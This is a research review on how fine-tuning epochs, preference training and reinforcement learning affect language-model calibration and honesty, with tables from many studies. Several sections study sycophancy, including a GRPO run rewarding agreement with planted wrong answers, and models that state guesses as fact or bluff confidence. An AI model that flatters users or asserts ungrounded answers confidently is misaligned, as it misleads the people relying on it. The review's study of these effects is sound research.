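An overconfident model can solve more problems on the first attempt but fewer over many attempts. Given two problems, a model that is certain of the right answer to one and of a wrong answer to the other will solve 50% of them, however many attempts it gets. A model that gives each right answer a probability of 10% will solve, on average, 10% on the first attempt, 81% within 16 attempts and nearly all within 256.

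After four epochs, the model failed to solve 37% of the test problems in about 4,000 attempts at each, up from 17.5% after one epoch. On most of those problems, the right answer must have had a probability below roughly 1 in 4,000, which means a log loss of more than 8 nats per problem. Chen and colleagues also recorded the probability of the answer the model reached by greedy decoding. It rose throughout training, and by the end only a small portion of the highly confident answers were right, which is evidence of overconfidence that pass rates alone can't provide. Their main results don't include ECE or held-out log loss by epoch, so they don't show how large the miscalibration was or where the likelihood optimum lay.

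Training on the easiest problems already lowered pass@256 late in the first epoch, when the model had not seen those problems before, so repetition wasn't the only cause here either.

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to train directly for success in N attempts. Their loss, called direct coverage optimisation (DCO), is the negative logarithm of the chance that the example answer appears at least once:

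$$\ell_{\text{DCO}} = -\log\big(1 - (1-p)^N\big)$$

Its gradient is the ordinary log-loss gradient multiplied by

$$F = \frac{N\,p\,(1-p)^{N-1}}{1 - (1-p)^N}$$

When N is 1, F is 1 and the loss is ordinary log loss. When N is 256, F is 0.88 at an answer probability of 0.1%, 0.21 at 1% and almost zero at 5%. Training therefore nearly stops raising an answer's probability once the model is likely to find it in 256 attempts, and the pressure towards certainty described earlier disappears.

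DCO limited the model's confidence and improved pass rates for large N, but it isn't a proper scoring rule when N is above 1. For the question whose answer is A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, expected DCO loss is lowest at a probability of 62% for A when N is 2, and 51% when N is 16. A model that minimised this loss perfectly would be underconfident. DCO helps keep several possible answers available during a search, but its probabilities would need correcting before anyone read them as degrees of belief.

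The damage was much milder when the model wrote out its reasoning. With ordinary log loss, pass@1 rose from 4.3% after one epoch to 9.9% after five, while pass@64 rose from 51.2% to 60.9% but had levelled off by the third epoch. The model's semantic confidence, estimated by sampling, rose only slightly. After five epochs, DCO gave a lower pass@1 than log loss (7.8%) but a higher pass@64 (64.3%).

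Kopiczko and colleagues found that repetition greatly improved pass rates, meaning the share of problems solved at least once in 4 or 16 attempts, depending on the benchmark. With the number of updates fixed, Olmo 3's pass rate rose from 40% at one epoch to 74% at 32. Olmo 3 was also learning to finish its answers, so this doesn't contradict the results on MATH. The comparison stopped at 16 attempts, whereas the largest losses on MATH appeared at 256 or more. Even so, Qwen3-8B's pass rate peaked at 71% with 16 epochs and fell to 61% with 128.

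### The missing experiment

Few of these results isolate the effect of epochs. Wang and colleagues come closest for multiple-choice questions, because they followed each run for 20 epochs at a constant learning rate. But more epochs also mean more updates, and they didn't compare training on repeated examples with training on the same number of new ones. Zhu and colleagues tested factual memory after each epoch, but stopped at three. None of these studies combined human ratings of the models' written answers with ECE measurements at the same checkpoints, so it is still unknown whether the epochs that improve a model's writing also harm its calibration.

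To test this directly, researchers would train separate copies of one base model on the same varied set of perhaps 5,000 example answers, for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 epochs. Each copy would go through a complete learning-rate schedule, so that all finished at the same learning rate. A second series of copies would train for the same numbers of updates, but on new examples instead of repeated ones. Any difference between the two series would come from repetition rather than the amount of training.

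Each model would need three kinds of measurement:

- held-out log loss and entropy, to locate the likelihood optimum
- blind human comparisons of its answers to ordinary requests
- accuracy, ECE, Brier score and log loss on factual questions from outside the training data, using semantic and verbal confidence as well as token probability

Every model should be tested on the same several thousand factual questions. Halving the width of Sahoo's interval for ECE would take about 4,000. Each setting also needs several runs with different random seeds. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), ECE varied between 4.1% and 9.6% across training-set sizes without a steady trend, and these differences were about as large as those between seeds.

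The researchers should also refit each model's temperature on a separate set of questions and then score the model again. This would distinguish exaggerated confidence from a lost ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

O'Neill and colleagues already have much of the setup in their runs of one to eight epochs. They would mainly have to add human raters, a series of runs on new examples for each epoch count, and a few thousand factual questions with known answers.

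## How much calibration is lost between a base model and an instruct model?

Across six recent pairs of open models, the instruct version's expected calibration error (ECE) on multiple-choice questions averages about 16 percentage points higher than the base version's. The increase ranges from 5 to 36 points, and accuracy rises in every pair. Much of the increase in ECE seems to come from the stages after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns from preferences or rewards instead of example answers.

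### The first measurements

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic's base models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. When a question listed its options by letter, the largest models gave the letters well-calibrated probabilities across a wide range of subjects. Calibration generally improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

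In a quick side experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested models fine-tuned from the same base models with RLHF. These looked badly miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three sets of questions. With two options, that temperature lowers a probability of 97% to 80%, and one of 99.9% to 94%. Since a single temperature worked on all three sets, RLHF had probably preserved most of the information about which answers were doubtful and inflated the models' confidence by a similar factor throughout. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that changing the temperature could not fix.

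OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that GPT-4, a much larger model, had an ECE of 0.007 on a subset of MMLU after pretraining and 0.074 after post-training, which included RLHF. The two versions had about the same average accuracy on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried.

An ECE of 0.074 sounds small, but OpenAI plotted the model's confidence in all four options of each question, not just the one it chose. Three of the four are wrong and usually get a low probability, so they dilute the error on the chosen answer. Suppose a model always gives one option 100% and the others 0%, and is right a fraction a of the time. Its ECE over all four options is

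$$\frac{1}{4}(1-a) + \frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{1-a}{3} = \frac{1-a}{2}$$

which is half of what it would be for the chosen answers alone. GPT-4 answered 86.4% of MMLU questions correctly. If it did about as well on the subset, and OpenAI computed ECE from the plotted bins, a model with no doubt about anything would have scored 0.068. The finished GPT-4 was therefore about as miscalibrated as if it had been certain of every answer.

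### Six recent pairs

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and instruct versions of six models on MMLU. Each instruct model was tested twice, once with the same plain text prompt as the base model and once with the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into user and assistant turns. This separates the effect of the training from the effect of the format.

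| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, instruct with template | ECE, base | ECE, instruct with plain prompt | ECE, instruct with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
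| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 68.1% | 72.9% | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report that instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1, and that the template added another 1.1 and 2.7 points. Instruction tuning alone more than tripled the average ECE. The Brier score also got worse for all six models, rising from an average of 0.153 to 0.217 with the plain prompt and 0.232 with the template, so the extra accuracy didn't make up for the worse probabilities.

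The increase in ECE from instruction tuning varies widely between models, and Gemma 3 4B accounts for about 40% of the total. With the template, it was right 58% of the time and nearly 100% confident. In each family, the smaller model's ECE rose at least about twice as much as the larger model's.

Fifteen of the 18 accuracies that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report are exact multiples of 1/285, so their test probably had only 285 questions, or five per subject. Even in a test that small, a 13-point average increase is far too large to be luck. The template's effect is less certain for any single model (it was only 0.002 for Qwen3 4B), but it had the same direction in all six.

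These figures are not on the same scale as GPT-4's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say they scored all four options, as OpenAI did, but their results are consistent with scoring only the chosen answer. If all four options were scored, a completely certain Gemma 3 4B would have an ECE of 0.21 by the formula above, which is half the reported value.

### An answer presented as the model's own

Asking instruct models about their confidence didn't restore the base models' calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model all four options in turn and asked how likely each was to be correct. When they read confidence from the probability of the word "true", the average ECE was 0.10 for base models and 0.29 for instruct models with the chat template. When they asked for a percentage, the averages were 0.39 and 0.61, respectively. Only one option in four is right, so a model that always replied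 "100%" would have an ECE of 0.75.

A second experiment tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. The researchers placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn, as though the model had written it, or the user's turn, and then asked the model for its confidence. On average, confidence was higher when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn, by 16 percentage points for the probability of "true", 18 for stated percentages and 27 for phrases such as "very high". ECE rose by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 respectively. GPT-5.2's confidence was also higher, by 8, 11 and 22 points, and the open models showed the same pattern on mathematics problems and on questions without listed options.

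Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would produce the opposite effect. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model takes an answer in its own turn as evidence that it was confident, since otherwise it would have answered differently. That inference would be sensible if the model had chosen the answer, but in the MMLU test the researchers inserted every option, right or wrong, so often it hadn't. The experiment shows that the label on a turn can shift a model's judgement, but it doesn't measure how overconfident a model is in answers it produced itself.

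Some of the effect may also come from wording, because the request for a percentage mentioned "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other. Since base models have no turns, the experiment can't show which stage of training creates the bias. SFT is a plausible source, because the assistant's turn in example conversations nearly always contains an answer that somebody considered good.

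### Sampled answers

Multiple-choice tests measure the probability a model gives to an answer letter, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues measured semantic confidence, the share of sampled answers with the most common meaning. They ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA (trivia), SimpleQA (harder factual questions), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics). They asked the models to answer in a few words, in a full sentence or, for mathematics, after writing out their reasoning, and sampled 50 answers per question.

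Base models were well calibrated in nearly every test that called for a short answer or a sentence. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer did well, whereas calibration improved with size in the multiple-choice tests by Kadavath and colleagues. Many instruct models were miscalibrated, typically overconfident.

The pattern changed when models reasoned in writing before answering. Base models that did so were underconfident on mathematics. For example, if a model gets every problem right in 60% of its attempts and scatters the other 40% among many different mistakes, its most common answer is almost always right, but its semantic confidence is only 60%. Instruct models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on the harder problems. Post-training therefore doesn't always produce overconfidence, and whether a model is overconfident or underconfident can depend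 on the difficulty of the questions.

Sampling answers to only one wording of a question can also misrepresent a model's confidence. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that prompts with the same meaning can produce very different distributions of answers. If a model gave the same answer 50 times to one phrasing but a different answer to another, the first 50 samples would overstate its confidence. Cox and colleagues spread the samples over several paraphrases, which made confidence a better guide to which answers were right.

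### Why rewards push towards certainty

After SFT, developers usually train a model further with preferences or rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred to the other. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether the model's final answer is correct. RLVR often uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

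Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trace the loss of calibration to these objectives. SFT minimises log loss, which is lowest when probabilities match the data. Reinforcement learning maximises reward, which has no such property. Take the earlier question on which answer A is right 70% of the time and B 30%. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that answers A with probability p expects

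$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

This is the average probability of the right answer, the improper score from earlier, and it keeps growing until p reaches 1.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the model's starting probabilities, measured by KL divergence and multiplied by a constant β. If the model starts with probability p₀ for A, the probability that maximises reward minus penalty satisfies

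$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{0.4/\beta}$$

A model that starts at the truthful 70% ends at 78% if β is 1 and at 99.2% if β is 0.1. The penalty limits the overconfidence but can't remove it, because any reward for being right moves a truthful model away from the true probability.

DPO has a subtler problem, since its loss is a kind of log loss. With y_w the preferred answer, y_l the rejected one, π the model's current probability and π₀ its probability before this stage, the loss is

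$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)/\pi_0(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)/\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns the number in brackets into a probability that people prefer y_w. If 70% of raters prefer A to B, the loss is lowest when this predicted preference is 70%. To reach 70%, the model has to multiply its original odds of A against B by (7/3) to the power 1/β. With β at 0.1, that factor is about 4,800, so a model that started with equal probabilities for A and B would end up choosing A 99.98% of the time. Its predicted preference would then match the raters' preferences exactly, but its probability for A would carry almost no information about the chance that A is right.

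Real training runs normally stop well before reaching these optima. The calculations give the direction of the pressure and show that it exists even when the model sees each example only once.

### Measurements after each stage

To find out which training stage damages calibration, we need checkpoints from one model's training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral 7B with two versions fine-tuned from it, one with SFT only and one with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This is the most direct evidence that preference training can harm calibration more than SFT does, though it comes from only one lineage.

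Xie, Liu and Yao trained separate copies of an instruct version of Qwen3 4B with three objectives (SFT, GRPO and DPO) on the same data, which covered seven benchmarks. SFT cut the average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, from 0.806 to 0.879. GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable.

The SFT result is less general than it looks. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so SFT was repairing a miscalibrated model. The training data also came from the same seven tasks as the test and included examples in which the model had to judge whether an answer was correct. Training with log loss on the same kind of question as the test should produce good calibration, but ordinary SFT on general conversations doesn't include such training.

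Other comparisons find that SFT alone does some harm to calibration. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, ECE generally rose during instruction tuning. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that SFT could harm calibration on a translated version of MMLU. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested Mistral and Llama models at base, SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints, with 22,267 questions per stage. First-token predictions became sharper at each stage, beginning with SFT, and DPO and RLVR then increased confident errors by a factor of up to 13.7.

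A count of confident errors does not measure calibration, however. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 95% confidence and gets 95% of them right. It is perfectly calibrated and makes 50 confident errors. A less informed model that was 70% confident in every answer would make none, because none of its answers would count as confident. The rising count is worrying for users, but part of the rise could come from models becoming more confident with good reason.

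ECE can also mislead in the other direction, by making reinforcement learning look helpful or harmless. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that after RLVR on an instruct version of OLMo 2 7B, ECE fell from 0.79 to 0.38 on questions like those in training and stayed at 0.48 on other tasks. Accuracy on the first set rose from 16% to 62%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence rose from about 95% to nearly 100% on those questions and from about 96% to 99% on the other tasks. It therefore had almost no room to become more overconfident, and its ECE improved only because more of its answers were right.

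Many published calibration error figures can't be divided between training stages. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports a severe ECE of 25% on medical exam questions for a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had been through both SFT and DPO.

Even experiments designed to isolate the training objective change something else. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compares copies of Qwen2.5 7B trained on the same mixture of mathematics problems through SFT or reinforcement learning. The SFT copy trained for two epochs on a larger model's solutions, after the researchers removed every solution with a wrong final answer. The reinforcement-learning copy learned from its own attempts, including the failures. Any difference in calibration could come from the objective or from which model wrote the solutions.

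### Entropy in reinforcement learning

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, examined how directly changing a model's entropy affected its confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. In some runs they added a term to the objective that rewarded high entropy, and in one run they added a term that penalised it.

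Before GRPO training, the model generally gave its right solutions a higher average token probability than its wrong ones. Afterwards, both probabilities were higher and the gap between them was narrower. Penalising entropy strengthened both changes, while rewarding it weakened them, and larger rewards weakened them more. Because the researchers set the strength of the entropy term themselves, this is better evidence of causation than a correlation between released models.

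The narrower gap alone doesn't show that the model lost its ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones, which is how Jin and colleagues interpret it. They measured the gap in log probabilities, which all approach zero as a model becomes more certain. If one solution averages −0.3 per token and another −0.6, halving both numbers halves the gap without changing which solution the model favours. AUROC would show whether the model had become worse at ranking right solutions above wrong ones. The experiment is also clearer evidence of sharper predictions than of miscalibration, because the average probability of a solution's tokens isn't the probability that its answer is right.

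Performance could improve without the fall in entropy. In one run, the researchers adjusted the entropy reward during training to keep entropy near its starting level. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose, and ended higher than in the run without the adjustment, where entropy collapsed and accuracy soon levelled off.

GRPO collects a batch of the model's answers and then updates the model on that batch one or more times. The study also found that, under the standard settings, more updates per batch made entropy fall faster and raised the reward on training problems. Average accuracy on mathematics tests improved by less than one percentage point, and the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell. Training on fewer or less varied problems also lowered entropy, although a model trained on about 600 problems performed about as well as one trained on all 17,000.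 Reinforcement learning can therefore overtrain a model too, so even if miscalibration arises at that stage, repetition could still be a cause.

### Rewarding agreement with wrong answers

Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B using GRPO with a reward that should have been especially harmful. The model received 1 point for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt, −1 for contradicting it and 0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for words that expressed certainty. A control model had one epoch of SFT on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers.

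On 1,000 MMLU questions, ECE was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 after SFT and 0.103 after the sycophantic training. The sycophantic model's differences from the original (p = 0.38) and from the SFT model (p = 0.41) could easily be chance, so despite the paper's title, the experiment didn't demonstrate a collapse in calibration.

Sahoo's result suggests that a short run of reinforcement learning, even one that rewards sycophancy, doesn't necessarily damage calibration the way it is damaged in finished instruct models. It doesn't show that sycophantic rewards are harmless. Training lasted only 750 steps, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Before training, Qwen3-8B had corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts, so the reward had to overcome some existing tendency to correct errors. The MMLU questions contained no planted answers, and Sahoo measured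 confidence from the probabilities of the option letters. A model could learn to agree with users in conversation without changing those probabilities.

### Why these comparisons can't convict overtraining

Developers change the training data, prompt format, objective and number of epochs when they turn a base model into an instruct model, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of training past the likelihood optimum. For example, one instruct model might have two epochs of SFT, stopping at the likelihood optimum, followed by DPO, while another has 16 epochs of SFT alone. If the two are equally overconfident, a comparison with their base models would give the same ECE for both, although only the second was overtrained.

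Knowing a model's training recipe narrows the possible causes of its overconfidence but doesn't identify the right one. According to Xie, Liu and Yao, Qwen3's final training stage was GRPO, which alone could explain the model's overconfidence. GRPO could also have increased or masked overconfidence that SFT had already caused. We can't tell which without calibration figures and held-out loss from the end of SFT. Even an SFT-only checkpoint isn't enough to show that overtraining was responsible, because a change of data and format can affect calibration in the first epoch, before any overtraining.

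Base models give well-calibrated probabilities on many of the questions that their instruct versions answer overconfidently, so these networks can represent uncertainty. Something in post-training changes the probabilities or how the model uses them.

Post-training doesn't always cause severe overconfidence. Llama 3.1 70B lost 5 points of calibration, while Gemma 3 4B lost 36. Xie, Liu and Yao found that GLM-4 9B, another post-trained model, had an ECE between 0.016 and 0.086 on four classification tasks, although its calibration was much worse when it judged its own answers to trivia questions.

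Overtraining isn't needed to explain the overconfidence of most chat models. In the Mistral lineage, miscalibration became severe only after DPO, and both DPO and reinforcement learning push models towards certainty even when no examples are repeated. Researchers looking for the effect of extra SFT epochs in a finished model would do better to test one like LIMA, which was fine-tuned for many epochs on 1,000 examples and had no preference training or reinforcement learning afterwards.

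## Does overtraining make a model less honest?

Overtraining can make a model produce more false statements, but the damage depends heavily on what the training examples contain. In the most direct experiment, training for 50 epochs on facts a model could already produce reliably barely changed its accuracy. The same training on facts it couldn't produce made it fail many questions it had previously answered correctly. Much less evidence exists on whether extra epochs make a model bluff more or misstate its confidence.

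### Four kinds of honesty

Suppose someone asks a model when a village bridge opened, and it replies "1931". The reply is true if the bridge opened in 1931. It is grounded if the model had learned the date, and ungrounded if the model guessed a plausible year, even correctly. If the model adds "I'm 90% sure", this confidence is calibrated if nine in ten of the answers it gives with that confidence are correct. The reply is sincere if it matches what the network internally represents as true, and insincere if, for example, the model only repeats a date the user suggested.

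A model can guess correctly without having grounds for its answer. It can also sincerely repeat a popular misconception that it absorbed in pretraining. Most experiments measure whether a model's statements are true rather than whether they are sincere, because nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, and vice versa. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions about the birthplaces of minor politicians and get 60 right.

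| | Token probability of each answer | Added statement | Token overconfidence | Stated overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | "I'm about 60% sure" | 38 points | 0 points |
| Model B | 60% | "I'm certain" | 0 points | 40 points |

Model A would do badly on the calibration tests of the previous two sections, but its users would know to check its answers. Model B would mislead its users despite doing well on those tests. Evidence that overtraining sharpens token probabilities is therefore not enough to show that it makes a model less honest.

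### How imitation could teach bluffing

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023 that SFT can itself teach a model to make things up. Leo Gao, another OpenAI researcher, had made a similar argument in 2021. The people who write example answers draw on knowledge that the model sometimes lacks. If a contractor correctly names the founder of an obscure company and the model has no information about the founder, it can't learn from the example to draw on its own knowledge, but it can learn to answer such questions with a confident name.

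An invented example shows how this follows from log loss. Suppose contractors know the answers to 95% of questions and write "I don't know" for the rest. The model can answer 60%, and whether it can answer a question is unrelated to whether the contractors can. When it can't answer, it also can't predict whether a contractor could, so its log loss is lowest when it gives "I don't know" a probability of 5%. It will therefore guess on 38% of all questions (95% of the 40% it can't answer). If it picks with equal probability from ten candidate answers, one of which is right, about 34% of its replies will be false.

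This model is at its likelihood optimum, and its probabilities accurately predict what a contractor would write. It states guesses as fact because contractors rarely express doubt, so stopping training earlier wouldn't fix this. Conversely, if a contractor writes "I don't know" to a question the model could answer, the example trains the model to withhold the answer.

Overtraining could still make matters worse. At the optimum, a user who asked the same question several times would get several different names, a sign that the model was guessing. If further training moved most of the probability onto one name, the model would usually repeat the same guess. Extra epochs also force the model to memorise answers it didn't know, which may disturb what it did know.

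### A test with known and unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, directly tested the effect of fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, which had to answer questions from memory. The questions came from Wikidata facts, such as "Who founded Science of Mind?"

To find out what the model already knew, the researchers asked it each question 170 times. They used ten prompts, each with a different set of solved examples, and took one greedy answer and 16 random samples per prompt. A fact was "highly known" if the greedy answer was right with every prompt, "maybe known" if it was right with only some, and "weakly known" if only random samples were ever right. About 36% of the facts were "unknown", meaning all 170 answers were wrong.

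The researchers then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size (about 6,000 examples) that differed in how well the model already knew the facts. They tested each fine-tuned model twice on questions about other facts, first when accuracy on a development set peaked (after 5 to 10 epochs) and again after 50 epochs, when the model had memorised every training answer.

| Facts in the training set | All test questions, stopped early | All test questions, 50 epochs | Highly known facts, stopped early | Highly known facts, 50 epochs |
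|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |

Repetition alone did little harm here, since the models trained on highly known or maybe known facts lost half a point or less overall. But 50 epochs on unknown facts made the model fail on over 40% of the questions it had answered most reliably before fine-tuning. With the natural mix, which is closest to what a careless developer might use, the model lost only 1.7 points overall.

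Early stopping helped because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At its peak accuracy, it had memorised most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to a model stopped at that point, but a large difference to one trained for 50 epochs.

Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a regression. If k is the share of the dataset made up of known examples that the model has memorised, and u is the same for unknown examples, test accuracy in percent is about

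$$36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u$$

In a dataset that is half known and half unknown, memorising the unknown half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points (8.3 × 0.5). In the experiment, accuracy on that mixture fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. This agreement isn't an independent check, because the regression used data from the same runs. The damage also spread to seven kinds of question absent from the training data, though the coefficients there were less than half as large. For example, training on unknown locations could make the model worse at naming founders.

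Gekhman and colleagues chose the early stopping point in this experiment by accuracy, so it is not the likelihood optimum. In the *Instruct-SkillMix* and Baseten experiments, which used datasets of similar size, held-out loss reached its minimum after about two epochs. If the same was true here, the models stopped after 5 to 10 epochs were already overtrained but had not yet lost accuracy. Accuracy fell later in training, as the models memorised facts they hadn't known.

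### Bluffing or forgetting?

The model answered every test question at both stopping points, so it couldn't have answered more often at the later one. Accuracy fell because some right answers became wrong, which doesn't by itself show that the model learned to bluff.

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learned to produce answers unconnected to its existing knowledge, and the spread to new kinds of question supports this. But storing new facts may simply have damaged old ones. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes such damage in a model that learned facts about one set of people and then trained on another. Its performance on the first set dropped rapidly, faster than it learned the second. Mixing the old facts back into the training data only partly helped. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that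 learning a new fact makes the name in it more probable even in unrelated contexts.

For weakly known facts, the base model sometimes sampled the right answer but never ranked it first. After 50 epochs of training on unknown facts, accuracy on these weakly known facts rose from 6.5% to 12.2%, which suggests that the training didn't simply erase old knowledge. It may have changed which answers ranked first, raising some right answers and lowering many more.

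An overtrained model's wrong answer is an honest mistake if the model has lost the fact, but closer to a lie if it still represents the right answer. To distinguish these cases, researchers could show the model its wrong answer alongside the correct one it used to give and ask which is true. If it reliably picked the correct answer, the knowledge would still be there.

### Changing the answers to unknown questions

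Another experiment by Gekhman and colleagues bears more directly on bluffing. In the dataset where half the questions were known and half unknown, they replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". They reported how many test questions each model answered and how many of those answers were right, which gives the following shares of all test questions.

| Training answers for unknown facts | Stopping point | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
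|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | stopped early | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| The correct answer | 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | stopped early | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

Training on correct answers produced far more false statements than training on "I don't know", as Schulman's argument predicts. The relabelled model also said "I don't know" to some questions it would have answered correctly. Extra epochs made it answer slightly less often but didn't make it assert more falsehoods, and the answers it gave stayed 61.8% accurate.

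The relabelling result also fits a finding by Kang and colleagues (2024), which Gekhman and colleagues summarise. When a fine-tuned model meets an unfamiliar question, it imitates the replies to unfamiliar examples in its training data. It gives a confident name if those replies were confident names, or admits ignorance if they were admissions of ignorance. Training for more epochs should reinforce whichever behaviour the model learned.

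Other research supports the claim that unfamiliar material is harmful. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that the usual sequence of SFT and reinforcement learning often makes a model state more falsehoods, and that training on new or unfamiliar text is one cause. Gekhman and colleagues report that Lin's team compared training examples written by the pretrained model itself with examples written by a version that could look up documents. The second set made the fine-tuned model less factual, presumably because the documents supplied facts it hadn't learned. Meta drew on this research when it fine-tuned Llama 3, choosing examples that matched what the model had learned in pretraining.

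The evidence on epochs is narrower. Gekhman and colleagues tested one model, on questions with short answers, and didn't measure its confidence. They note that a similar study by Ren and colleagues (2024) reached compatible results but used relatively short training runs. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* also criticises earlier work for relying mainly on closed-book questions and for mixing different types of knowledge during training. A typical instruction dataset contains essays, code and summaries as well as facts, and it is unclear how much 16 epochs on such a mixture would train a model to make up answers.

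### InstructGPT made up less

The finished InstructGPT models, often cited as evidence that fine-tuning makes models more truthful, had only two epochs of SFT. Ouyang and colleagues report that they made up information in 21% of closed-domain tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-3. In these tasks, such as summarising an article, the output should contain only information from the input. The relevant figure for overtraining is the one for the separate SFT models, which were trained for 16 epochs.

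That figure appears in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement that accompanied the paper. It gives average fabrication rates across three model sizes of 41% for GPT-3, 17% for InstructGPT (slightly lower than the paper's 21%) and 8% for the models trained with SFT alone, which were the most heavily overtrained in the project.

This doesn't refute Schulman's argument. The contractor who wrote an example summary had the same article as the model, so the summary didn't need to contain anything the model couldn't know. Closed-domain examples teach a model to stick to its source, and 16 epochs of them may teach this thoroughly. GPT-3 was also a weak comparison, since a base model often continues the text instead of doing the task.

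TruthfulQA is a better test of what a model asserts from memory because it asks about common misconceptions without supplying a source. Ouyang and colleagues used trained classifiers to score whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. A reply such as "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. The table shows their results for the 175-billion-parameter models, first with a plain question-and-answer prompt and then with an added instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless the model was completely certain.

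| Model and prompt | Not true | True but uninformative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, plain | 71.6% | 3.3% | 25.1% |
| SFT, 16 epochs, plain | 48.5% | 24.4% | 27.1% |
| InstructGPT, plain | 28.8% | 2.3% | 68.9% |
| GPT-3, told to be certain | 56.2% | 19.6% | 24.2% |
| SFT, 16 epochs, told to be certain | 14.8% | 64.6% | 20.6% |
| InstructGPT, told to be certain | 39.0% | 29.5% | 31.5% |

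With the plain prompt, the SFT model gave many fewer false answers than GPT-3, but hardly any more useful ones. Nearly all of its improvement came from avoiding the question. When told to answer only if certain, it gave a false answer to just 15% of questions. If 16 epochs of training had made the model bluff habitually, it should have given more false answers and avoided fewer questions.

Reinforcement learning seems to have raised the share of answers that were both true and informative, from 27% to 69% with the plain prompt. It may also have raised the rate of fabrication in closed-domain tasks, but that comparison is confounded because InstructGPT had fewer epochs of SFT and some pretraining text mixed in during reinforcement learning. The pretraining text may also explain why InstructGPT gave more false answers than the SFT model when told to be certain. Under the same instruction, a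 version trained with reinforcement learning but without the added text gave false answers to only 5.6% of the questions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic scores overstated the gains from reinforcement learning. In their human evaluations, the improvements over GPT-3 were small but significant.

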